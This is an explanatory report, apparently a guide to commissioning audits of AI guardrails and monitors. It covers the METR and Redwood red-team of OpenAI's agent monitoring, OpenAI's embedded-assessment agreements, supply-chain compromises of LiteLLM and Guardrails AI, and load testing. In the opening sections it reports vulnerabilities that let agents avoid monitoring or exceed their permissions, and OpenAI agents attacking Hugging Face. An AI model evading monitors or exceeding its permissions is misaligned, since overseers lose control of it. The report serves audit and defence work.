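From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two outside researchers examined the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the company intends. One researcher came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits. Two people for three weeks is about six person-weeks, the same as the budget in the guardrail example.

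In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) mainly wanted to estimate what fraction of the agents' activity OpenAI's monitoring system covered, and to find out whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to the monitor's prompts and configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers from the monitoring, safety and security teams. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

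METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including ways agents might have avoided monitoring or exceeded their permissions. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public received only a broad summary, on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to this, and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

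This is good evidence that the monitoring system had weaknesses on 21 July that OpenAI's own staff had missed or not yet fixed. It is much weaker evidence about the system in October, because OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring during the review, and Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate the changes in progress. Only OpenAI has said that the patches work. A fix review could have tested that claim, perhaps in a few days.

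The redactions are also a problem because the reviewers in the monitoring pilot could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expect more transparency in future evaluations. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. On the AAL scale, the pilot's code access and interviews resemble AAL-2, but its three-week length and single-system scope are closer to AAL-1.

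### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had only two days on site at first, and six in total after later visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication.

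OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors who will work inside the company and includes protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the programme to a voluntary White House accord. The agreements differ a good deal.

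Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the clearest terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

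Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models used only inside OpenAI, even if the worst problem is in one of them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redaction. This allows people other than OpenAI's managers to act on the findings, though the public would have no way of knowing whether they did.

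Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether training rewards such behaviour. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, so it knows the subject well but has a relationship to protect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

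METR plans two assessments. The first looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts). METR may set its own priorities within that run. The second is a further review of the monitoring system, but the two sides have only preliminarily agreed to it. That review would be a good opportunity to test the fixes that Rein and Kaufman did not verify.

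Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be useful, but it does not provide the same independent check on OpenAI as an assessment whose main product is a public report.

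Critics focused on the limits to access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The critics are right about that, though the access is still deeper than outside evaluators have usually had.

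Permission to talk to reviewers also achieves little if employees are afraid to use it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and argue that it has left colleagues unsure which contacts with outsiders the company allows. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. This is their side of a dispute with their former employer, but any reviewer who relies on interviews should want the company's rules on outside contact in writing.

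Several terms remain unclear. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, notes that METR will work with "agreed access", which nobody has defined, and on a narrower scope than METR proposed in October. Mother Jones also found no explanation of what Goodfire's "deep access" includes. Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro reports whether OpenAI is paying Apollo, METR or Goodfire. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. It is too early to know how often OpenAI will refuse a request or redact a finding, and the published reports will be the best evidence.

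### Contract terms

The best time to settle these questions is before the work starts, when there are no findings to argue over. The company in the example could put the following terms in its contract:

- The company pays a fixed fee whatever the reviewers find. The reviewers disclose any other work they do for the company, and agree how long they will wait before taking a job there.
- The company may reject individual reviewers only because of security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest.
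- The reviewers may propose changes to the scope during the work. The report lists every request for access, the company's answer, and the effect of any refusal on the conclusions.
- The contract includes the scope statement, so that the access it promises is binding.
- The reviewers may approach any employee who works on the guardrail. The company tells its staff in writing that they may answer candidly and will not suffer for it.
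- The contract specifies which devices the reviewers use, where they keep their notes, and when they destroy them.
- The reviewers may publish after an agreed period for repairs, such as 60 days, even if the company has not finished them.
- The company may redact only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The reviewers may disclose that redactions exist and whether these affect their conclusions.
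- If the company quotes the report in public, it also publishes the reviewers' own summary.
- The fee includes a fix review. Until the reviewers have done it, neither side describes a repair as verified.
- The full report goes to the board or to a senior person who is not responsible for the launch date, and the same person settles disputes.

A detection test needs additional terms, because the tester's own equipment may be faulty. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that model activity in tests by two outside partners had gone beyond the intended boundaries, and the testing firm Irregular traced its customers' incidents to one faulty test scenario. A commentary in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, argues that most contracts cover only the customer's own test and not the infrastructure that several customers share. It proposes three terms:

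- The tester keeps a dated record of every run, including the version of the harness, the network access actually in force, the targets, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards.
- If the tester finds a serious defect in equipment that the customer's runs used, it notifies the customer, even if the defect came to light during someone else's test.
- The customer may ask later whether any of its past runs used a configuration that turned out to be faulty, and the tester must check its records and answer. The contract should say how long the tester keeps those records, because nobody can answer the question once the logs are gone.

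## Auditing the code and the release process

Once the contract is signed, the guardrail company gives its reviewers the code, the settings exported from production and a copy of the system to attack. Reviewers usually start with the design, then run automated tools, and spend much of the remaining time reading code. A hypothetical flaw in the company's rule files illustrates what reviewers can find at each step.

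### From the design to a confirmed flaw

Reviewers learn the design by studying documents and asking engineers how data moves through the system. This tends to reveal missing controls and misplaced trust. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists two flaws in which a change of encryption keys could identify users who were supposed to stay anonymous. A search for coding errors might miss such a flaw, because every program involved could be running as written. In the example, the reviewers learn that rule files reach the filter servers either when staff save them in the administrator panel or when an engineer sends them through the update channel.

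Auditors next use automated scanners, which search code for risky patterns without running it. Related tools compare the software's third-party packages with lists of known vulnerabilities, or look for passwords left in files. These tools find familiar mistakes quickly and thoroughly, but they can't take into account what the software is for. In the safetensors audit, Dahlgren and colleagues ran nine tools, which led to three of the ten findings: a crash on malformed input, Python packages without fixed versions, and too few tests with hostile inputs. The other seven apparently came from reading the code or from tests the consultants wrote.

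AI models have made scanning much faster. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how the foundation scanned 230 of its code repositories in three days in August with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Repairs were still under way when it published the account. A company can run scanners before the audit so that it doesn't pay specialists to find what a tool would have found. A clean scan is weaker evidence of safety when someone is trying to fool the scanner. Trail of Bits bypassed several scanners, including one from Cisco, that check AI agents' add-ons for malicious content.

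In the example, a scanner finds nothing wrong with the code that loads rule files. The code reads the blocking score and rejects any value below 0 or above 1, which looks correct.

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed or unusual inputs. In its simplest form, it finds crashes, hangs and memory errors. To also find wrong decisions, the reviewers must state a rule that should always hold. Here they choose this rule: "If the filter gives a message the maximum score of 1.0, the gateway blocks it under every rule file that the servers accept."

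The fuzzer soon breaks this rule with a file whose blocking score is NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number is false, so the servers find the score neither below 0 nor above 1 and accept the file. When the gateway then tests whether a message's score is at least NaN, the result is also false, so it doesn't block the message. Safetensors also failed to check for NaN, but the auditors rated this informational because it was much less serious in a library that only stores numbers.

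Trail of Bits reports that fuzzing critical functions also uncovered problems in Gradio. The firm says the model GPT-5.5-Cyber built a good fuzzer for the compression library zlib in a day, work that once took skilled researchers weeks. Fuzzing is poor at finding permission errors, because a request from someone without permission can still be well formed.

Manual review is better at finding such errors and others that depend on what the software is supposed to do. The Gradio team said that many of the issues required a deep understanding of how people use Gradio. One was a race condition, a flaw that depends on the exact timing of two operations. An attacker could use it to redirect users' traffic and steal their files or conversations.

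The most notable safetensors finding also depended on knowing how people use the software. The library didn't check whether a file contained extra data after the model's weights, so an attacker could build a file that was valid in two formats. Two programs could then load different models from the same file. This matters for a guardrail because the company might inspect the supplier's filter model with one program and run it with another, and so approve a model that its servers never use.

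Before reporting a problem, reviewers try to confirm it on a running copy. In the example, they install the rule file with NaN, send a message that the filter scores at 1.0, and watch it reach the chatbot. The log shows an ordinary "allow". They also ask how the NaN could get into the file and learn that staff prepare the rules in a spreadsheet, whose export script writes NaN for an empty cell. An employee could therefore switch off the filter by leaving a cell blank.

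Reviewers can't always settle how serious a problem is. Dahlgren and colleagues found that a tool for converting older model files could run malicious code, but left the severity as "undetermined". A buyer should ask what information would settle such a rating, since the company may be the only one that can look it up.

### Rating severity

A severity rating describes how much damage a flaw could do, and many reviewers also rate how hard it would be to exploit. Dahlgren and colleagues gave the flaw with the two-format files medium severity and low difficulty, meaning an attacker could easily cause moderate damage. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines such judgements into a number from 0 to 10. The scorer answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can work over the network, needs an account, or needs a victim to do something.

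These scales assume an attacker, so they fit some faults in safety software poorly. The NaN flaw can occur without an attack, and it would turn off the filter for every user while the logs looked normal. A reviewer might still reasonably rate it as medium, because only authorised staff can publish a rule file. The company should ask the reviewers to rate each finding a second time against the requirements in the scope, which would place the NaN flaw among the most serious they could find.

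A flaw's severity rating also affects whether anyone fixes it. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF)'s *2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the audits that the fund arranged for open-source projects. Reviewers made 231 findings. The projects fixed all 16 rated critical or high and all 34 rated medium, but only 80% of the 181 rated low or informational. About 36 findings therefore stayed open, and any that the reviewers had rated too low would most likely be among them.

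### The report and the fix review

A useful finding states where the flaw is, what could happen, how to reproduce it and how to repair it. Good reports also address the cause. Dahlgren and colleagues traced several findings in the safetensors library to a file format that nobody had fully specified. They advised its developer, Hugging Face, to document the format in the short term and, in the long term, to replace the part that different programs could read differently.

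The auditors also graded the codebase by category. Memory safety and error handling were strong, while arithmetic, data handling and documentation were weak. These grades give readers some idea of where undiscovered flaws are likely to be. For instance, the library had good tests for normal use but few for malicious inputs.

A company can make the fix review a condition of release. Suppose the guardrail company repairs the NaN flaw by making the administrator panel reject the value. The repair appears to work when the reviewers repeat their test through the panel. They know from the design that files sent through the update channel bypass the panel, so they test that route too, and the filter switches off again. The company has to move the check to the servers that load the file.

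Repairs can also go beyond the individual findings. After the audit, the Gradio team deleted a lot of code and settings left over from an earlier version of the server behind its sharing service, which left less for an attacker to exploit and for the next auditor to read.

### What published audits found

Trail of Bits carried out all three audits in this table.

| Audit | Effort | Total findings | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Undetermined |
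|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors, 2023 | 2 person-weeks | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradio, 2024 | 4 weeks | 27 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| WhatsApp Private Processing, 2025 (made public in 2026) | 12 weeks | 28 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The safetensors and Gradio audits are older but unusually well documented. The Gradio audit's four weeks are probably person-weeks, since the client said that the team did its work "within 2 weeks", which would fit two people. CyberInsider (2026) reports that six consultants took part in the WhatsApp audit and that Meta addressed all the issues before releasing the feature.

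Findings per week are a bad measure of an auditor. The Gradio audit produced almost seven a week and the WhatsApp audit just over two, but WhatsApp's system was much more complicated, and the auditors spent part of their time understanding its design. The results also aren't a fair sample of AI software, because they come from one firm and a client is probably more willing to publish an audit once it has fixed the problems.

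More recent audits have tended to target particular risks. In January and February 2026, Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch, which runs AI models on phones and other small devices. OSTIF reports that the audit focused on how the software reads model files, whether it handles memory safely, and whether it checks the data it loads. These are sensible priorities for auditing any guardrail that installs models from a supplier.

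Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024) groups its findings by whether people use Gradio on their own machines, on a server, or through a shared link. A fourth group covers the release process, which turns source code into the package that users install. A set of automated jobs, called a build pipeline, usually carries out this process. Gradio's pipeline used outside components without fixing their exact versions (known as pinning), so someone who changed one of these components could have tampered with a release or stolen passwords.

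Trail of Bits rated this finding low, but Hugging Face listed it among the major vulnerabilities. Hugging Face also disclosed that a GitHub researcher had separately reported a way to run untrusted code in Gradio's pipeline and extract secrets from it. The safetensors auditors also gave a low rating to their finding about Python packages without fixed versions. In 2026, attackers did considerable damage through a pipeline component whose version was not fixed.

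### Guardrail packages as targets

Guardrails AI is a widely used Python package for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. It has recently had two coding flaws and a malicious release.

HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) describes a flaw that made the package run some of the text in its configuration files as program code. A developer who loaded a stranger's guardrail configuration could therefore have run the stranger's code. Automated scanners are good at finding this class of flaw because programmers usually introduce it through a few well-known functions. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, first contacted the project on 8 July 2024, and a fix came out on 17 September.

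NVD's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how the Guardrails AI package installed extra checks from its online hub. The installer downloaded a description of each check and ran a script named in it without first verifying that the script was safe. Anyone able to publish to the hub could have run code on the machines of users who installed their check. Reviewers who draw trust boundaries should notice that this crosses one, because the installer runs instructions that come from outside.

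OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), from a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the installer flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. The 2024 flaw scored 7.8. The scorer of the installer flaw assumed that an attack needs no action by the victim, although the victim has to install the malicious check. Changing that one assumption would lower the score to 8.8, which is "high" instead of "critical". A company deciding what to repair first should read the assumptions behind a score as well as the number.

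On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, without relying on a flaw in the package's source code. According to the project's explanation, relayed in Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, someone had stolen an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated jobs in the project's repositories. These jobs exposed the publishing credentials, which the attacker used to upload the release.

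Gurucul, a security company, compared the release with the previous version and found about 15 added lines in one file. On Linux, these lines downloaded and ran another program as soon as an application loaded the package. According to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), security researchers identified the release within about two hours, and the source code of version 0.10.0 was clean. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* lists 0.10.0 and the later 0.10.2 as unaffected.

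The maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their own systems, but this is limited reassurance because the malicious code ran on users' machines and contacted a server elsewhere. Guardrails often run alongside API keys and private messages, so adding one to make a chatbot safer may also give an attacker a new way to reach that data.

### The LiteLLM compromise

OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the Guardrails AI release to TeamPCP, a group that researchers had also linked to an attack on LiteLLM in March. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call more than 100 AI models through one interface. A monitor or evaluation harness that uses models from several companies could well depend on it, even though LiteLLM isn't itself safety software.

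The attack started with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that many projects run automatically in their build pipelines. Akamai (2026) reports that on 19 March, TeamPCP used an access token it had stolen from Trivy's project three weeks earlier. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, describe what followed:

1. The attackers took over Trivy's repository and published a malicious version of the scanner.
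2. LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy whenever it ran a security scan, so it downloaded the malicious one without checking it.
3. The scanner read the credentials stored in the pipeline, including those for publishing on PyPI, and sent them to the attackers.
4. On 24 March, the attackers used these credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and keys from users' machines.

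In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame the attack on three weaknesses in the company's pipeline. All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials that only the publishing step needed. Those credentials were long-lived and still worked when the attackers used them. The pipeline also did not pin the scanner's version. Fixing any one of these would probably have stopped the attack, and a reviewer could have found all three by reading the pipeline's configuration.

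An audit of LiteLLM's source code alone would have missed the attack because the attackers did not change the source code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that they appear to have uploaded malicious packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Users who installed LiteLLM from PyPI that morning would have received malware that was not in the repository.

To catch this, someone has to examine the published package. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware, confirmed it by downloading the package into an isolated container and looking inside (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*). LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images with the source code they were supposed to contain, and all of them matched. PyPI (2026) announced its second outside audit in April, but auditing PyPI itself would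 not have helped much, because even an index with no coding flaws would accept an upload made with a valid stolen credential.

The malicious PyPI releases did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and the other software it needs. LiteLLM builds this image from a list that pins the version of each package, and the image did not rely on the malicious releases. People who built their own images that day without specifying a LiteLLM version could still have received the malware. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, which found that 88% had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases.

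Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. None of them explains the difference. PyPI's figure probably deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they are affected. A company searching its own records should use this period, the longest of the four, because a few extra hours of logs take little work to check.

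PyPI also used its figures to estimate how many users pin their versions. The downloads averaged about 780 a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 installations of LiteLLM in a normal minute, so PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

Pinning a version number helps, but recording the file's hash as well is better. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko reproduce LiteLLM's initial repair, which downloads a fixed version of Trivy but does not check its hash, so it would still accept a malicious file that an attacker had substituted under the same version number. Dholakia and Jaff planned to move to verified hashes, short-lived publishing credentials and separate environments for scanning and publishing.

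PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been more than enough for both LiteLLM and Guardrails AI. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets those fixes through.

In the guardrail example, the reviewers have a week and a half for the update channel and should spend some of it on the build pipeline. They can list every program that runs there, including security scanners, and record which credentials each can read. They can then build the guardrail from the agreed commit themselves and compare the result with what is on the production servers.

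### What a clean report means

People call a report clean if the reviewers found nothing or if they found problems and later confirmed the fixes. The second kind is often more reassuring, because the reviewers evidently looked hard enough to find something. After reviewing the fixes to Gradio, Trail of Bits concluded that Hugging Face had sufficiently addressed all the reported issues. Hugging Face called the audit a major step, but noted that nobody can prove that software has no vulnerabilities.

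A report without findings means that particular people, with limited access and time, found no flaws in a particular version. Dahlgren and colleagues point out that automated tools may miss unusual cases or fail to finish. The strength of the evidence depends on the effort behind it. A lack of findings is fairly good evidence that a gateway has few easily found flaws if two specialists spent two weeks on it, fuzzed it and recorded the attacks that failed, but very weak evidence if they ran a scanner for an afternoon. Some projects have not had even basic checks. In Alpha-Omega's survey of open-source AI projects, the auditors set up fuzzing for one that was previously untested.

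When two reviewers examine the same code separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws they both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws in the gateway and reviewer B finds 10, of which 6 are the same. B has found 6 of A's 12, or half. If B is equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, then B's 10 are about half of all the flaws:

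Estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both reviewers will find those, especially if they use the same scanners. Their findings then overlap heavily even if each has found only a small share of the difficult flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

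For example, suppose that 5 of the 6 shared flaws were easy ones that any competent reviewer would have found. Then A found 7 difficult flaws and B found 5, with 1 in common. Applying the formula to the difficult flaws alone gives 7 × 5 / 1 = 35. Adding the 5 easy ones brings the total to 40, so the same review results now imply 24 undiscovered flaws instead of 4. The second estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single shared flaw, but it shows how far off the first could be.

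The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on how the gateway handles messages and B on how it handles late verdicts, they will share few findings even if each does an excellent job. They also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. With such small numbers, one such decision can change the estimate considerably. Counting 5 shared flaws would give an estimate of 24, and counting 7 would give about 17.

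Published audits rarely contain enough information for this calculation. Meta had both NCC Group and Trail of Bits review its WhatsApp system, and heise online's *Writing Help* adds their 21 and 28 findings for a total of 49. That total counts any shared flaw twice, so the number of different flaws could be from 28 to 49. The two firms also had different scopes and worked at different times, which would make an estimate unreliable even if the overlap were known.

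A company that wants to use the method should have both reviewers examine the same version of one important part without seeing each other's notes, then compare their findings. In the example, two people could each spend a week on the gateway, which would use the two person-weeks already set aside for it, but neither would have time to go as deep as one person with both weeks. A high estimate of the remaining flaws would be a good reason to pay for more review, while a low estimate is less informative because the reviewers may have found the same easy flaws.

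## Testing detection and capacity under load

The gateway's code shows what the guardrail does when a verdict is late, but not how often verdicts will be late. That depends on how fast customers send messages and how long the filter takes to check each one, so somebody has to measure it. The company in the example has separate budgets for a load test and a detection test, but it will learn more if it runs them together, because the filter can't catch messages it doesn't finish checking in time.

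### What to measure

Load testers usually report four numbers. Throughput is how many requests a system completes per second. The median delay is the time within which half the requests finish, and the 99th-percentile delay is the time within which 99% finish. The error rate is the share of requests that end in an error.

Median delay can be low even when some requests are very slow. One version of the small filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), running on a Tesla T4 graphics processor, had a median delay of 41 milliseconds but a 99th percentile of 326 milliseconds. For a service with 1,000,000 requests a day, the slowest 1% is 10,000 requests.

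A load test of a guardrail needs a fifth measurement, the share of messages that reach the chatbot without a verdict. The error rate might not include these messages. If the gateway fails open, a customer whose message went unchecked still gets a normal answer and the testing program records a success, so the error rate could be zero even if every check timed out.

### Where to place the measuring points

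A measured delay is hard to interpret unless the report states the points at which timing started and stopped. *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026) follows a request from the customer's device to the model and back, and numbers the points on that path from t0 to t12. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that engineers circulate before they agree on an internet standard. It was written by one independent researcher and expires in February 2027. A company that wants its testers to follow it should attach a copy to the contract, because the next version may differ.

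Four of the intervals are useful for a guardrail:

| What it measures | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| The wait a customer notices | The customer's device sends the message (t0) | The first word of the answer arrives (t12) |
| Time to let a message through | The message reaches the filter (t3) | The filter passes it on (t5) |
| Time to block a message | The message reaches the filter (t3) | The filter makes its decision (t4) |
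| Time to check an answer | The answer's first word reaches the filter (t9) | The filter releases it (t10) |

In the example, the most important interval starts when the gateway sends a message to the filter and ends when the gateway receives the verdict, because the gateway's timeout limits this wait. The gateway's clock records both times. Gaikwad recommends measuring within one component where possible, since the clocks on two machines may differ.

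Testers can easily start the clock too late, when the filter begins work on a message, and miss the time the message spent in the queue. That wait makes up most of the delay on a busy system. Testers also need to count messages as they reach the chatbot. If 1,000 arrive and the logs contain only 990 "allow" verdicts, ten got through unchecked.

The testers can measure how much the guardrail slows the chatbot down by running the same traffic with and without it. *SoK* (2025), an academic comparison of guardrails, defines "extra delay" as the difference between the two average response times.

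### Running the test

The testers start from the company's own traffic. Its logs might record, for example, an average of 11.6 messages a second, a peak of 16 on most evenings, and a peak of 19 during a product recall last year. The simulated messages should resemble the real ones in length, language and variety. If the testers send one message over and over, the service may reuse a stored verdict and appear faster than it is.

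The proportion of difficult requests can matter as much as the total number. Some guards check most requests with a fast method and send only the doubtful ones to a large language model. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes one such guard, which stops users of a web service from reaching data they have no right to see. In a test with 300 simultaneous requests, 10% needed the language model. Throughput was 232 requests a second without the guard and 42 with it. The median delay was 27.7 ms, but the 99th percentile was nearly two seconds, which a test with only easy requests would have missed.

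Testers must also choose how the test program times its messages. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of simulated users each wait for a reply before sending another message. When the guardrail slows down, the users slow down too, so the load never exceeds the guardrail's capacity. Suppose the guardrail can check 20 messages a second and the test has ten simulated users. Each check then takes about half a second on average, and hardly any exceed a one-second timeout, however long the test runs.

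An open-loop test sends messages at a chosen average rate, with random gaps, whether or not earlier replies have arrived. This resembles real traffic, because customers don't wait for each other. The draft *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) requires this method for measuring how a system behaves near and beyond its capacity. GuideLLM, a free testing tool from the software company Red Hat, can generate both open-loop traffic and closed-loop traffic, in which new messages wait for earlier replies.

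The testers then raise the rate in steps. Gaikwad goes from 10% to 120% of the estimated capacity and spends at least a minute at each level. For the guardrail, this means going from 2 to 24 messages a second. A minute at 2 a second produces only 120 results, whereas a reliable 99th percentile needs at least 1,000, so the slowest step should last more than eight minutes. The guardrail has reached its limit if any of these things happen:

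- The queue keeps growing during the step.
- The guardrail completes fewer than 90% of the messages that arrive.
- The 99th-percentile delay is more than ten times the median at low load.

The company can use the results to decide how many servers to buy. In an example from Red Hat, the goal was for a chatbot to start answering within 200 ms. One server met this goal for 99% of requests at about 10.7 requests a second, so Red Hat estimated that 1,000 requests a second would take about 100 servers. This assumes that doubling the servers doubles the capacity, which may not be true if the servers share a database or login service.

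Steps of a few minutes don't reveal faults that build up slowly, so the testers should also hold the traffic at the evening peak for several hours. In eight hours at 16 messages a second, the guardrail handles 460,800 messages. By then its logs may have filled a disk, a small memory leak may have taken up a lot of memory, or a temporary credential may have expired.

Finally, the testers break something the guardrail depends on while the traffic continues. They could stop the filter model, disconnect the log storage or make the login service respond slowly. A slow service often does more harm than a stopped one because it keeps the gateway waiting instead of refusing connections at once, as a stopped service usually does. The testers record how many messages reach the chatbot unchecked, whether an alert reaches a person, and how long the guardrail takes to recover. They should do this on an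 isolated copy with recovery procedures ready, as Gaikwad advises for tests that push a system beyond its capacity.

These tests can also expose mismatched timeouts. In Gaikwad's example, the gateway times out after 10 seconds, but the model behind it keeps running and finishes after 12, when nobody is waiting for the result. Similarly, if the guardrail's gateway stops waiting for a verdict after one second, it should also cancel the filter's check of that message. Otherwise, an already overloaded filter wastes time on verdicts that will arrive too late.

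### The guardrail as a queue

A simple model shows why delays rise so sharply near the limit. Messages arrive at random, at a steady average rate. One server checks them in order and can handle 20 a second on average. The time each check takes also varies at random, with many short checks and a few long ones. If the arrival rate is below 20, the chance that a check takes more than one second, including the wait in the queue, is:

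P(more than 1 second) = e^−(20 − arrival rate)

The same model gives the median and the 99th percentile.

| Messages a second | Median delay | 99th-percentile delay | Checks over one second | Late checks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (near the average) | 87 ms | 0.6 seconds | 0.03% | about 14 |
| 16 (evening peak) | 173 ms | 1.2 seconds | 1.8% | about 1,050 |
| 19 (product recall) | 693 ms | 4.6 seconds | 37% | about 25,000 |

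If the gateway has a one-second timeout and fails open, roughly these shares of messages reach the chatbot unchecked. The recall brings only 19% more traffic than the evening peak but about 24 times as many unchecked messages. The median response time stays under a second during the recall, so staff who watch only the median might think the guardrail was handling the load.

The formula does not apply at 20 messages a second or more, because the queue grows without limit. At 22 a second, the queue grows by two messages every second. After about ten seconds, 20 messages are waiting and a new one waits about a second for its verdict. After ten minutes, 1,200 are waiting and the filter is a minute behind. Even if traffic then drops to 12 a second, the filter needs two and a half minutes to catch up, and almost every verdict is late until it does.

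The model leaves out bursts of messages, which are common and lengthen delays. Check times may also vary less than it assumes, which would shorten delays. Most large services have several servers, and a GPU can often check messages in batches, but the model includes neither. It also assumes that the arrival rate stays constant long enough for the queue to settle, and that the filter finishes every check even after the gateway has given up. Fewer checks will be late if the gateway cancels those that time out, and more will be late if it resends them. The company can use the model to plan the test, but it needs the test to measure the real percentages.

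### Failing open or closed

If the guardrail failed closed instead, about 1,050 customers an hour would get an error message at the evening peak. During the recall, more than a third of messages would fail, which most customers would regard as an outage. Many would also press "send" again. If every failed message were resent once, the rate would rise from 19 messages a second to about 26, which is more than the filter can handle, so it would soon block nearly everything.

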